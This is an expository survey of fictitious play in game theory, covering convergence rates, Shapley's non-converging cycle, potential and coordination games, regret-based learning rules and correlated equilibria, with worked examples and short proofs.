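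The authors found the games through a long exchange with AI models, starting in the summer of 2026. Working with OpenAI's ChatGPT, they first found a game with rate $t^{-1/4}$ and then the general recursion. An internal version of Google's Gemini 4 Pro helped simplify the construction and the proof. ChatGPT also helped write the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. While preparing the paper, they learned that a team at Google had obtained a similar result with its own AI system for finding proofs.

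Because $k$ can be arbitrarily large, no single polynomial rate holds for all zero-sum games, even if the constant may depend on the game. Fictitious play still converges in all of these games, as Robinson's theorem guarantees.

The slowest possible rate for a game of a given size is still unknown. In the new family, a game with $n$ options has an exponent of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while Shapiro's bound allows one as small as $1/(2n-2)$. Fictitious play is known to come close to that bound only when ties are broken adversarially. It is also unknown which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. Karlin's conjecture is still unsettled for games with random payoffs, though simulations support it.

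The slow rates have little practical bearing for now. The players need about $10^{67}$ rounds to complete the first full phase of the pattern for $k = 4$, and about $10^{351}$ for $k = 5$. The payoffs in the 20-option game are fractions with numerators of up to 320 digits. Abernethy and colleagues chose the parameters to make the proof work and do not claim that such sizes are necessary. To check the theory, they wrote a program that verifies whole blocks of rounds at once in exact arithmetic. It followed the 20-option game for $6 \times 10^{88}$ rounds, and the gap matched the predicted curve to about two parts in a hundred billion.

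### Reaching the equilibrium set without settling

All of these rates concern the duality gap, and a small gap does not imply that the players' strategies look like an equilibrium. Brandt and colleagues give a three-option example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −ε |
| B | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| C | ε | ε | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose C, which beats both other options by a tiny amount ε. If both start with A, B's total payoff is then 1 and C's is ε, so both switch to B. B draws with itself, so its total stays at 1, while C's grows by only ε per round. With ε = $2^{-20}$, the players choose B for over a million rounds before either tries C. During this time, the duality gap after $t$ rounds is $2/t$, which shrinks faster than Karlin's rate. The strategies are as far from equilibrium as possible, but a best-responding opponent could gain almost nothing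 against them.

Something else can go wrong when a game has many equilibria. The average strategies approach the set of equilibria but need not settle on one, and the tie-breaking rule alone can keep them moving. If every payoff in a game is zero, every option is always a best response, and a player with a perverse rule can keep the averages swinging forever. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games no tie-breaking rule can make them settle. A small example is

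$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1/4 \\ 0 & 1 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column player loses exactly 1/4 by choosing the third option, whatever the row player does, and always choosing it is the column player's only equilibrium strategy. The row player has a range of equilibrium strategies, because any mixture that uses the first row between 25% and 75% of the time guarantees 1/4.

Suppose the row player's average is inside that range and the first row currently has the larger total. The column player picks the safe option, which adds 1/4 to both rows' totals, so the row player keeps choosing the first row until its share passes 75%. The column player can then do better with the second column. After a few rounds of that, the second row has the larger total, the row player switches, and the first row's share starts falling towards 25%. Getting from 75% down to 25% triples the number of rounds played,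 so each swing lasts about twice as long as everything before it. The swings never shrink, but the gap still goes to zero because the column player needs only a handful of rounds away from the safe option each time the direction reverses.

Moon's theorem covers games in which neither player has an option that is always worse than another, and the row player's equilibrium strategies all use every row and fill a region of full dimension. The row player must also start outside that region, as any player with no history does. Inside the region, the inertia in the example always carries the average through to the edge. To show that the average cannot settle on the edge, Moon counts the rounds in which the column player leaves the safe option. These rounds always favour some rows over others, so the rows that fall behind need more and more such rounds to catch up. For the average to settle, every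 row would have to catch up regularly, which would eventually take more of these rounds than had been played in total.

Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have a unique equilibrium, so the problem arises mainly in games with structured payoffs, such as small whole numbers. In those games, a player who plans to stop once their own average stops moving may wait forever. Someone who knows the payoff matrix can instead stop when Brown's upper and lower bounds on the value are close enough, because those bounds converge.

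### Faster variants

To see where fictitious play loses time, it helps to write it as a rule for moving the average strategies. If $i$ and $j$ are the current best responses, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,x_t + \eta\, e_i, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,y_t + \eta\, e_j, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{t+1},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the strategies that always play $i$ and $j$. Each average moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a pure best response. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published an optimisation method of this kind in 1956. At every step their method finds the corner of the feasible region that looks best from the current point and moves part of the way there. Fictitious play is the Frank–Wolfe method with a step size set in advance.

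Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, prove that if $i$ and $j$ are still best responses after one of these steps, the step multiplies the duality gap by exactly $1-\eta$. The row player's best payoff becomes $(1-\eta)$ times its old value plus $\eta A_{ij}$, and the smallest column payoff changes in the same way, so the $\eta A_{ij}$ terms cancel in the difference. When $\eta = 1/(t+1)$, the gap times the number of rounds, $D$, therefore stays the same. $D$ grows only when a step goes past the point at which a different option becomes best. If that never happened, the gap would shrink like $1/t$.

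In continuous-time fictitious play, the players adjust their averages smoothly, so they switch at the exact moment when two options are equally good. Christopher Harris proved in 1998 that this version converges at the rate $1/t$. According to Markakis and Santorinaios, Harris also claimed the same rate for ordinary fictitious play, but dividing the smooth process into separate rounds slows it down. Wang's game shows how much slower convergence can be.

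Anticipatory fictitious play, which Cloud, Wang and Kerr introduced in 2023, is meant to avoid overshooting. Each player works out what the opponent would choose next under ordinary fictitious play, adds that choice to the opponent's record, and plays a best response to the result. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they choose rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. After these six rounds, each player has chosen each move exactly one third of the time. From then on the players repeat paper, scissors, rock, and the gap is never more than $2/t$, compared with roughly $4/(3\sqrt{t})$ for ordinary fictitious play from the same start.

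Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, note that with this extra foresight a round takes four best-response computations instead of two, and that in the worst case the number of rounds still grows in proportion to the number of options. They instead study an older variant in which each player adds random noise to the totals before choosing the largest. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that there is at least an even chance of reaching a gap of 0.01 within about 172,000 rounds when each player has ten options, and within about 527,000 when each has a million. The bound therefore grows slowly with the number of options. But each round requires adding noise to every option's total, which is impractical when there are too many options to list.

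Markakis and Santorinaios keep the direction of each step and change its length. Their "almost greedy" method chooses the $\eta$ that minimizes the duality gap, subject to a small minimum $\delta$. Without the minimum, the method can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, when both players start with rock, the best first step is 2/3 of the way towards paper. Paper and scissors are then tied as best responses. If the players pick paper again, no step in that direction reduces the gap, so the method stops with a gap of 2/3. A forced step of size $\delta$ breaks the tie but limits the final accuracy. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the gap levelled off just below 0.01.

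On random games with 50 and 500 options per player, the gap fell roughly in proportion to the number of options divided by the number of rounds. Each round takes more computation than in ordinary fictitious play because the method searches for the best step, but it was still much faster overall. On a 50 × 50 game it reached a gap of $10^{-4}$ in about 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play on the same computer.

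The theory behind the method is weaker than these timings. Standard proofs of fast convergence for Frank–Wolfe methods rely on the objective being curved, but payoffs in a matrix game are linear in each player's strategy. The paper's theorem gives a rate of $O(1/(\kappa_A T))$ after $T$ rounds, where $\kappa_A$ is based on the ratio of a best response's lead over the other options to the duality gap. The authors could not bound $\kappa_A$ for any class of games. The proof also needs this ratio to be at least $\kappa_A$ at every step, but the paper defines $\kappa_A$ as the largest value of the ratio over all pairs of strategies. The smallest value is zero, because the lead shrinks to zero as the strategies approach a tie. The evidence for the $1/T$ rate is therefore mainly experimental.

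## Games that are not zero-sum, 1961–2026

Brown's rule also applies to general-sum games, since each player can still play a best response to the other's average strategy. If both averages converge in a two-player game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. This is because an option that keeps a share of a player's average must keep being a best response to the opponent's average, so it is also a best response to the limit of that average. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, proved this for fictitious play and a wider family of similar rules. The result leaves open whether the averages always converge.

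Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, recalled an early conjecture that Robinson's theorem would extend to every game, with the players' average strategies converging to an equilibrium or to a set of compatible equilibria. K. Miyasawa had proved this in 1961 for two-player games in which each player has two options.

Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs against one particular choice of the opponent doesn't change that player's best responses, and neither does multiplying all of the player's payoffs by a positive number. Unless one player has an option that is better whatever the opponent does, these two operations can turn almost every two-by-two game into a zero-sum game or a game in which both players always earn the same. Fictitious play converges in all three cases, and therefore in almost every two-by-two game.

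Miyasawa's proof that fictitious play converges in two-by-two games assumed a particular tie-breaking rule. *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* (Monderer and Sela, 1996) gives an example where it fails to converge when players may break ties as they like. Later theorems therefore usually exclude "degenerate" games, in which a player earns the same from two options against some choice of the opponent. In all other two-by-two games, fictitious play converges under any tie-breaking rule.

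### Shapley's cycle

Shapley showed that the conjecture fails as soon as each player has a third option. In this example, Shapley gives the row player 1 for matching the column player's choice. The column player gets 1 for choosing the option just before the row player's, where 3 comes before 1. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
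| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose each option one third of the time and earn 1/3 per round on average.

Suppose both players start with option 1 and change only when another option has a strictly larger total. The row player wins the first round, and the column player, who would have won with option 3, switches to it. Now the column player is winning, and the row player eventually switches to 3 as well. The loser always switches, and the players go through the same six joint choices for ever:

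| Run | Row's choice, column's choice | Rounds | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 4–7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 8–14 | 7 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 15–26 | 12 |
| 6 | 2, 1 | 27–45 | 19 |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 46–74 | 29 |
| 8 | 1, 3 | 75–118 | 44 |
| 9 | 3, 3 | 119–184 | 66 |

Run 9 shows why the runs get longer. It ends when the column player's total for option 2 overtakes the total for option 3. At the end of run 5, option 2 was within a point of option 1. Option 1 then gained 19 points in run 6. Option 3 caught up with option 1 in run 7 and gained another 44 points in run 8. Option 2 therefore starts run 9 about 19 + 44 = 63 points behind, and it gains one point per round. In general, each run is as long as the previous run and the run two before that combined (runs 8 and 6 in the case of run 9), plus three rounds because a player switches only when another option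 is strictly ahead.

As the runs get longer, the three extra rounds become negligible and the length of each run approaches $\theta$ times that of the one before, where $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$, so $\theta \approx 1.466$. Shapley states this for a whole cycle. In the limit, each run of (1, 1) is $\theta^6$, or about 9.9, times as long as the previous one.

In rock-paper-scissors the runs also lengthen, but each new run is a smaller share of all rounds so far, so the averages converge. In Shapley's game the latest complete run stays at about 32% of the total. Whenever a player abandons an option, that option accounts for about 59% of the player's choices so far, and the other two for 28% and 13%. The averages approach a six-sided loop around the equilibrium and never get close to the equilibrium itself.

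The example has many tied payoffs, but Shapley also proved the result for a class of games with the same cycle and no tied payoffs within a row or column. In that class the runs grow exponentially under any tie-breaking rule. The argument also applies when players take turns and in continuous time. Shapley suspected that fictitious play can fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition.

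Failing to reach equilibrium does not hurt the players here. They never play a combination of moves that gives both nothing, so one of them gets a payoff of 1 in every round. In the long run, each player's average payoff moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the 1/3 they would earn at equilibrium.

With three players, fictitious play can fail to converge even when each player has only two options. In 1993 James Jordan published a three-player version of Matching Pennies in which the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. At the only equilibrium, everybody tosses a fair coin. If all three start with heads, only the third player is losing, and eventually switches to tails. The second player then starts losing and switches, followed by the first, and after six switches all three are back at heads. Apart from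 rounding, each run between switches is as long as the previous two together, so the lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers. Each player's share of heads keeps swinging between about 19% and 81%.

### Games with shared interests

Dov Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in every game with identical interests, where all players receive the same payoff. For two players, the argument is short enough to give here. Let $A$ be the common payoff matrix and $\Phi_t = x_t^\top A y_t$ the payoff of the two average strategies after $t$ rounds. If $i$ and $j$ are the next best responses, then

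$$\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t = \frac{g_t}{t+1} + \frac{(e_i - x_t)^\top A\,(e_j - y_t)}{(t+1)^2},$$

where $g_t$ is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

The second term is at most a constant times $1/t^2$, so its sum over all rounds is finite. The common payoff is at most the largest entry of $A$, so the sum of $g_t/(t+1)$ must be finite too. If $g_t$ kept returning to some level $\varepsilon > 0$, it would stay above $\varepsilon/2$ each time for a number of rounds proportional to $t$, because the averages change by at most a constant times $1/t$ per round. Each return would add at least a fixed amount to the sum, so infinitely many returns would make it infinite. Therefore $g_t$ tends to zero.

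This proof relies on both players' gains adding up in a common payoff that is bounded above. A zero-sum game has no such payoff, so Robinson needed a different argument.

The result extends to potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A best response depends only on differences between payoffs, so players choose as they would if this function were everyone's payoff. In one example, drivers choose among roads, and the delay on each road depends on how many drivers take it.

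Berger proved convergence for a larger class, ordinal potential games, provided that the players take turns as in Brown's original method. In these games, the shared function must go up whenever a player's payoff goes up, but not necessarily by the same amount, which is a much weaker condition. Among games with two options for one player and three or more for the other, a randomly chosen game has no chance of meeting the exact condition, even after rescaling the payoffs, but a positive chance of meeting the ordinal one.

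Berger's proof needs almost no calculation. Suppose the row player switches from $i$ to $k$ just after the column player has chosen $j$. Before that choice, $i$ had at least as large a total as $k$, and afterwards $k$ has at least as large a total as $i$, so $k$ must earn more than $i$ against $j$. By the same reasoning, if the column player then switches, the new option must earn that player more against $k$. Every switch therefore raises the shared function. Because there are finitely many pairs of options, the switching must stop, and the players end up repeating one pair of pure strategies, which is an equilibrium.

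The argument fails if the players move simultaneously, because both can switch at once and end up worse off than either expected. Berger conjectured that play still converges in almost all such games.

### Other games that converge

*Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* (Berger, 2003) proves convergence for Berger's other class of games, which does not require shared interests. One player has two options, the other has any number, and neither has tied payoffs. The proof is for continuous time, where the averages move smoothly. Berger tracks only two numbers: the share of the first player's first option and that option's current payoff advantage over the second. The share rises when the advantage is positive and falls when it is negative, so play moves clockwise in a rectangle.

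The path cannot cross itself, so if it does not converge it must approach a closed loop. Berger uses similar triangles to show that any such loop with more than four sides would imply another with two fewer sides, and that a loop with four sides is impossible. Two numbers are not enough to describe play when each player has three options, so the argument does not rule out Shapley's cycle. Berger stated that the result also holds for ordinary fictitious play but omitted the calculations as tedious.

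Christian Ewerhart and Kremena Valkanova showed in 2020 that Robinson's theorem extends to games with more than two players in which each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour in a network, provided that payoffs sum to zero across the whole network. Jordan's game is also a network of two-player games, but its payoffs do not sum to zero. For example, all three players lose if the first and third show heads and the second shows tails.

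Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, note that fictitious play is also known to converge in games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting options that are worse than another whatever the opponent does. Players never choose the options deleted first, so the weight on these options in the averages shrinks towards zero. The options deleted next then stop being best responses, and so on until only the solution is left.

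### Exponential time in potential games

Convergence in potential games can take extremely long. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed identical-interest games in which the number of rounds grows faster than exponentially with the number of options. This is the version with four options per player, where both players receive the number in the chosen cell:

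| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the cell worth 7. If the players start in the bottom left corner, they spiral towards the middle, visiting every cell with a positive payoff from lowest to highest. They switch in rounds 2, 4, 11, 38, 174 and 990, reaching the 7 on the last switch.

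Each switch takes longer because the next option starts with a total payoff of 0. When the players reach the cell worth 6, the column player already has a total of 815 for column 2. Column 3 would earn 7 per round, but its total is 0 because the row player has never chosen row 2 before. Column 3 gains only one point per round on column 2, so the players stay in that cell for 816 rounds.

In larger versions, the players stay at a cell worth $k$ roughly $k$ times as long as they stayed at the previous one. At that rate they need about 4.6 million rounds to reach the best cell with six options each, and more than $10^{15}$ with ten. Panageas and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of rounds proportional to $4^n\left((n/2-2)!\right)^4$ for $n$ options, under any tie-breaking rule. The averages are not close to an equilibrium before then. With a random start, the players still begin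 in the bad corner with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected time still grows faster than exponentially.

In the slow zero-sum games of the previous section, the duality gap shrinks steadily. Here, by contrast, the players make no lasting progress until they find the right cell, and after that the averages approach the equilibrium at a rate of $1/t$.

Smoothing the players' choices does not solve this. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) studied a family of rules in which players gradually shift probability towards the options with the best record, instead of always playing the single best one. In a variant of the spiral game with $m$ options, these rules can need $2^{\Omega(m \log m)}$ rounds, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $m \log m$. The bound for fictitious play has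 the same order of growth, so the result does not show that smoothing is worse.

The bound is much worse for fictitious play with many players. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed a potential game with $n$ players and only two options each that can take $2^{\Omega(2^n)}$ rounds. Each combination of choices in such a game corresponds to a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, and when one player switches, play moves along an edge. The construction uses a long path through the corners that never passes next to an earlier part of itself, called a snake in the box. Every player earns 1 at the first corner of the path, 2 at the second and so on, and 0 off the path.

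The players have to follow the whole path, because no single switch can take them past the next corner. They stay at the $k$-th corner for at least $(k-1)!$ rounds. The longest such path in seven dimensions has 51 corners, so seven players would need more than $10^{62}$ rounds to reach its end.

### Averages that converge while the players never coordinate

Even where the averages converge, the players' actual choices may look nothing like an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps illustrate this with a game in which two players earn something only if they choose different options:

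| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the row player chooses top two thirds of the time, and the column player chooses left two thirds of the time. Suppose each player begins with an imaginary record of the opponent's past choices, with a weight of 1 on the first option and $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, on the second. The irrational weight prevents ties.

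Top is the better reply as long as twice the weight on right exceeds the weight on left. At the start these are 4.47 and 1, so the row player chooses top, and by symmetry the column player chooses left. Both earn nothing, and each adds 1 to the weight on the opponent's first option. After four such rounds the numbers are 4.47 and 5, so they switch to bottom and right and again earn nothing. In the next round the numbers are 6.47 and 5, and both switch back. From then on they repeat a cycle of top and left twice, then bottom and right once.

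Each player's average strategy therefore converges to the equilibrium mixture of two thirds and one third. But the players always switch together, so neither ever earns anything. If they drew their choices independently with the same frequencies, they would coordinate in 4/9 of the rounds and each earn an average of 2/3 per round. The averages record how often each player uses each option but not which choices occur together.

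This can lead a third player to choose wrongly. In an example from Fudenberg and Kreps, the third player's best choice depends on whether the first two land on the main diagonal (top and left, or bottom and right) at least two thirds of the time. If the third player tracks each opponent separately, the estimated frequency is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, but the first two are on the diagonal in every round. Tracking the opponents' joint choices gives the right frequency, but the third player's beliefs can then converge to something that is not a Nash equilibrium, because players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium.

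The example depends on its symmetry. Fudenberg and Kreps note that in two-by-two games with generic payoffs, the players' choices become uncorrelated in the long run, but they conjectured that in some larger games correlation lasts without special payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for most starting records, the players almost never choose the same move in the long run, though independent players would do so a third of the time.

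Random tie-breaking helps players coordinate in the simplest coordination games, where failing to coordinate gives a payoff of zero. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, proved that players in these games almost surely end up coordinating if they remember the whole history. Players who remember only a fixed number of recent rounds may never do so.

In larger coordination games, the averages themselves may fail to converge. Foster and Young consider games in which each player does best by matching the other, so matching on any option is an equilibrium. In one example, two groups of academics each choose one of three doctrines and one of its two variants, and both want to make the same choice. From some starting points, they always agree on the doctrine but never on the variant. Each disagreement eventually makes another doctrine look better to both groups,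 so they switch to it together and disagree about its variants instead. The first four disagreements last 2, 14, 74 and 374 rounds, and each later one lasts about five times as long as the one before.

A single mistake that led the groups to coordinate once would end this miscoordination for good, so Foster and Young built a more robust example. Two people who are in love but are not allowed to communicate ride a merry-go-round every day, and each picks one of seven pairs of horses in advance. They most want to sit side by side, and otherwise prefer to be roughly opposite, where they can see each other. From some starting points they keep moving around the ring forever, always three or four places apart, and the time between moves more than doubles every two moves. The same happens with any larger odd number of pairs.

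According to Foster and Young, the failure occurs because fictitious play gives too much weight to the distant past and has too little randomness to break out of an unproductive pattern. Forgetting the distant past is not enough to prevent it, because in some two-by-two coordination games, players who consider only the last $m$ rounds, for any $m$, miscoordinate forever if they miscoordinate in the first round.

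Players with limited memory can learn to coordinate if their replies include some randomness. Suppose each player replies to a random sample of at most half of the last $m$ rounds. Because the two players see different samples, they sooner or later match by chance. Once they have matched on one option for $m$ rounds in a row, every sample shows only that option, and they stay with it. Foster and Young conjectured that a learning rule needs both forgetting and randomness to guarantee coordination in every coordination game.

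## Regret and the limits of learning rules, 1957–2026

Randomness also protects a player against a hostile opponent. Most of the theorems so far assume that everyone follows fictitious play, but an opponent may instead try to exploit the player. The usual measure of a learning rule's performance is regret, the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the player's actual total. A rule has no regret if its regret per round tends to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

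### Follow the leader

Computer scientists call the rule of choosing the option with the largest total so far "follow the leader", and Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes it as the one-player version of fictitious play. A hostile opponent can make it fail completely. In this example, with two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, the opponent always arranges for the current leader to earn nothing:

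| Round | Totals before the round | Choice | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 (tie) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 and 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After 100 rounds the player has earned nothing, while always playing option 1 would have earned 50, so the regret is 50. After 10,000 rounds it is 5,000, growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

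Every deterministic rule can have high regret against an opponent who can predict its choices. In each round, the opponent can give the chosen option a payoff of 0 and every other option a payoff of 1. The player scores nothing, but the player chose at least one option in no more than half the rounds, so always choosing it would have averaged at least half a point per round.

Fudenberg and Levine found in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (1995) that fictitious play has low regret if it rarely switches options. Consider an imaginary player who sees each round's payoffs in advance and picks the option that will have the highest total payoff after the round. Before the round, that option's total was no larger than the old leader's, so the highest total rises by no more than the imaginary player earns. Over all rounds, this player therefore earns at least as much as the best fixed option.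 Fictitious play makes the same choice except in rounds that end with a switch, and in each of those it earns less by at most the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. Its regret is therefore at most the number of switches times that difference.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players using fictitious play switch moves about 30 times in 900 rounds, which limits each player's regret to about 60, and the actual regret is 20. In Shapley's cycle, the runs of the same move grow exponentially, so the players switch less often and their regret per round goes to zero, although their average strategies never approach the equilibrium. In the table above, by contrast, every round ends with a switch.

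### Hannan's random head starts

In 1957 the statistician James Hannan published a remedy, which was to add random noise to the totals before picking the leader. Hartline presents a version that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala analysed in 2005. Before play starts, the player flips a coin for each option until it lands heads, which happens with a small probability $\epsilon$ on each flip. Each option gets a head start equal to its number of tails times the largest possible payoff $h$. The player then follows the leader as usual, with the head starts included in the totals.

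With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the leader in any given round is more than $h$ ahead of the next option, so one round's payoffs cannot overturn the lead. The player then makes the same choice as the imaginary player who knows the payoffs in advance. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes this more reliable, but it also makes the head starts larger and more misleading. With the best compromise, the expected regret per round over $n$ rounds with $k$ options is at most

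$$2h\sqrt{\frac{1+\ln k}{n}}.$$

For two options and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.026 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the average head start is about 76 points. In the example above, the totals never differ by more than half a point, so the head starts almost always determine which option leads. The player then stays with that option throughout and earns about half a point per round, as much as the best fixed option.

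If an opponent might work out the head starts by watching the player's moves, the player can draw new ones every round.

### Smooth fictitious play

Fudenberg and Levine's 1995 rule has the player choose options at random, with better options more likely. The player still estimates the opponent's strategy by its average $y$, but chooses the mixture $x$ that maximises

$$x^\top A y - \tau \sum_i x_i \ln x_i .$$

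The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the mixture, which is zero for a pure strategy and largest when all options are equally likely. The number $\tau$, often called the temperature, sets how much the player values randomness. At the maximum, $(Ay)_i - \tau(\ln x_i + 1)$ must be the same for every option. Solving for $x_i$ gives the softmax formula:

$$x_i = \frac{e^{(Ay)_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(Ay)_k/\tau}}.$$

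Against the scissors-heavy program described earlier, rock earns 0.4, scissors 0 and paper −0.4. With $\tau = 0.1$ the formula gives rock a probability of 98%, and the player earns 0.39 per round. With $\tau = 1$ it gives rock 47%, scissors 32% and paper 21%, and the player earns 0.10.

The entropy of a mixture of $k$ options is at most $\ln k$, so a smoothed reply with temperature $\tau$ earns at most $\tau \ln k$ less than a best response. Smooth fictitious play with a fixed temperature guarantees nearly the best payoff in hindsight, but a small regret per round can remain however long the game lasts.

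Smoothing also moves the point where two such players come to rest. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock's win over scissors pays 2, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. Two smooth players come to rest at 27%, 50% and 23% with $\tau = 0.1$, and at 37%, 39% and 24% with $\tau = 1$.

Lowering the temperature during play removes these drawbacks, but only if it falls slowly enough. If $\tau$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, a lead of half a point in the totals has the same effect in round 10,000 as in round 10. In the two-option example, the player then keeps favouring the leader by the same margin, and the leader always earns nothing, so regret grows in proportion to time. The exponential weights rule avoids this by applying a softmax to the totals, with a sensitivity that is set lower for longer games. Its regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. Adding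 Gumbel noise to the totals and following the leader gives the same choice probabilities. Replacing entropy with other penalties gives a family of rules that Anagnostides and colleagues showed to be slow in potential games.

Low regret is a modest goal. If an opponent alternates between heads and tails, a player who guesses right half the time has no regret, because always guessing the same side would do no better. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, therefore let the player keep separate records for different situations, such as rounds after heads and rounds after tails. With those records, smooth fictitious play soon guesses right almost every time. The player must choose the categories in advance, and their number must grow slowly compared with the number of rounds.

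Regret also doesn't account for how a player's moves affect the opponent's later moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who always defects has no regret against any opponent. Yet against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, always cooperating would earn far more.

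### Replies that are only nearly best

Exact best responses are impractical in large games, and a player who learns from experience has only estimates of the payoffs. Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, established how much error fictitious play can tolerate. Let $\sigma_t$ be the strategies of all players after round $t$, and let $b_\epsilon(\sigma)$ be the set of replies that earn each player within $\epsilon$ of a best response to $\sigma$. A generalised weakened fictitious play process is one that satisfies

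$$\sigma_{t+1} \in (1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\sigma_t + \alpha_{t+1}\left(b_{\epsilon_t}(\sigma_t) + M_{t+1}\right).$$

Each round moves the strategies a fraction $\alpha_{t+1}$ of the way towards a nearly best reply, with some noise $M_{t+1}$. Ordinary fictitious play has $\alpha_t = 1/t$ and no error or noise. The definition has three conditions:

- The steps $\alpha_t$ shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the players can always correct an earlier mistake.
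- The error $\epsilon_t$ shrinks to zero, at any speed.
- The noise averages out. Over any stretch of rounds whose steps add up to a fixed amount, its weighted sum goes to zero as play continues.

Leslie and Collins proved that every such process approaches the set of equilibria in three classes of game: zero-sum games between two players, potential games, and games without tied payoffs where one player has two options. As the steps shrink, the process follows the path of continuous-time fictitious play more closely. Ben van der Genugten had introduced the weakened version in 2000, but proved convergence only for zero-sum games with steps of $1/t$ and particular sequences of errors.

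The extra freedom allows steps that shrink more slowly than $1/t$, which give recent rounds more weight. This is useful because the opponent's strategy changes. Softmax replies are also allowed if the temperature falls to zero.

Leslie and Collins also constructed a process for players who see only their own rewards and may not know they are in a game. Each player estimates what every option earns and moves its strategy a little towards a softmax of the estimates. The process has the required form, with $\sigma_t$ now the players' current strategy. In the games covered by the theorem, the current strategies approach equilibrium, not only their averages.

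Later programs that learn their replies by trial and error, often with neural networks, rely on this theorem because their replies are never exactly best. The theorem does not cover a program whose error stops shrinking, and it gives no rate of convergence.

### From no regret to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, two players with low regret must have average strategies close to equilibrium. Farina gives a proof that takes a few lines. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the mixed strategies that the row and column players use in round $t$, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ their averages over $T$ rounds. The players' regrets are

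$$R_T = T\max_i (A\bar q)_i - \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^\top A q_t, \qquad S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^\top A q_t - T\min_j (A^\top \bar p)_j .$$

The row player's actual earnings are the column player's losses, so the two sums cancel when we add the regrets. Dividing by $T$ leaves

$$\frac{R_T + S_T}{T} = \max_i (A\bar q)_i - \min_j (A^\top \bar p)_j ,$$

which is the duality gap of the average strategies. If both players' regret per round goes to zero, so does the gap.

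The quantity $D(t)$ in Robinson's proof is therefore the sum of the two players' regrets. Sorin's *On Some Global and Unilateral Adaptive Dynamics* (2011) includes a proof that the regret of a player using fictitious play is never negative. Together with Robinson's theorem, this implies that when two such players face each other, each player's regret per round tends to zero and their average payoffs converge to the value of the game.

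A regret bound also guarantees a speed. If both players use exponential weights in any game with ten options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap is below 0.01 after about 370,000 rounds. Shapiro's bound for fictitious play in a game of that size was $10^{36}$ rounds, even ignoring constants. Counterfactual regret minimisation, used in many poker programs, extends this idea to games with hidden information by tracking regret separately at each information set. The proof covers only the average strategies, and the current strategies may circle the equilibrium forever.

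### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Low regret guarantees less in games where the players' payoffs do not sum to zero. A player's average regret is how much more they would have gained per round by always playing the best single strategy against the others' choices. If no player has positive average regret, the frequencies of the players' joint choices form a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play from which no player would gain by switching in advance to one fixed strategy. This holds for any number of players and any payoffs.

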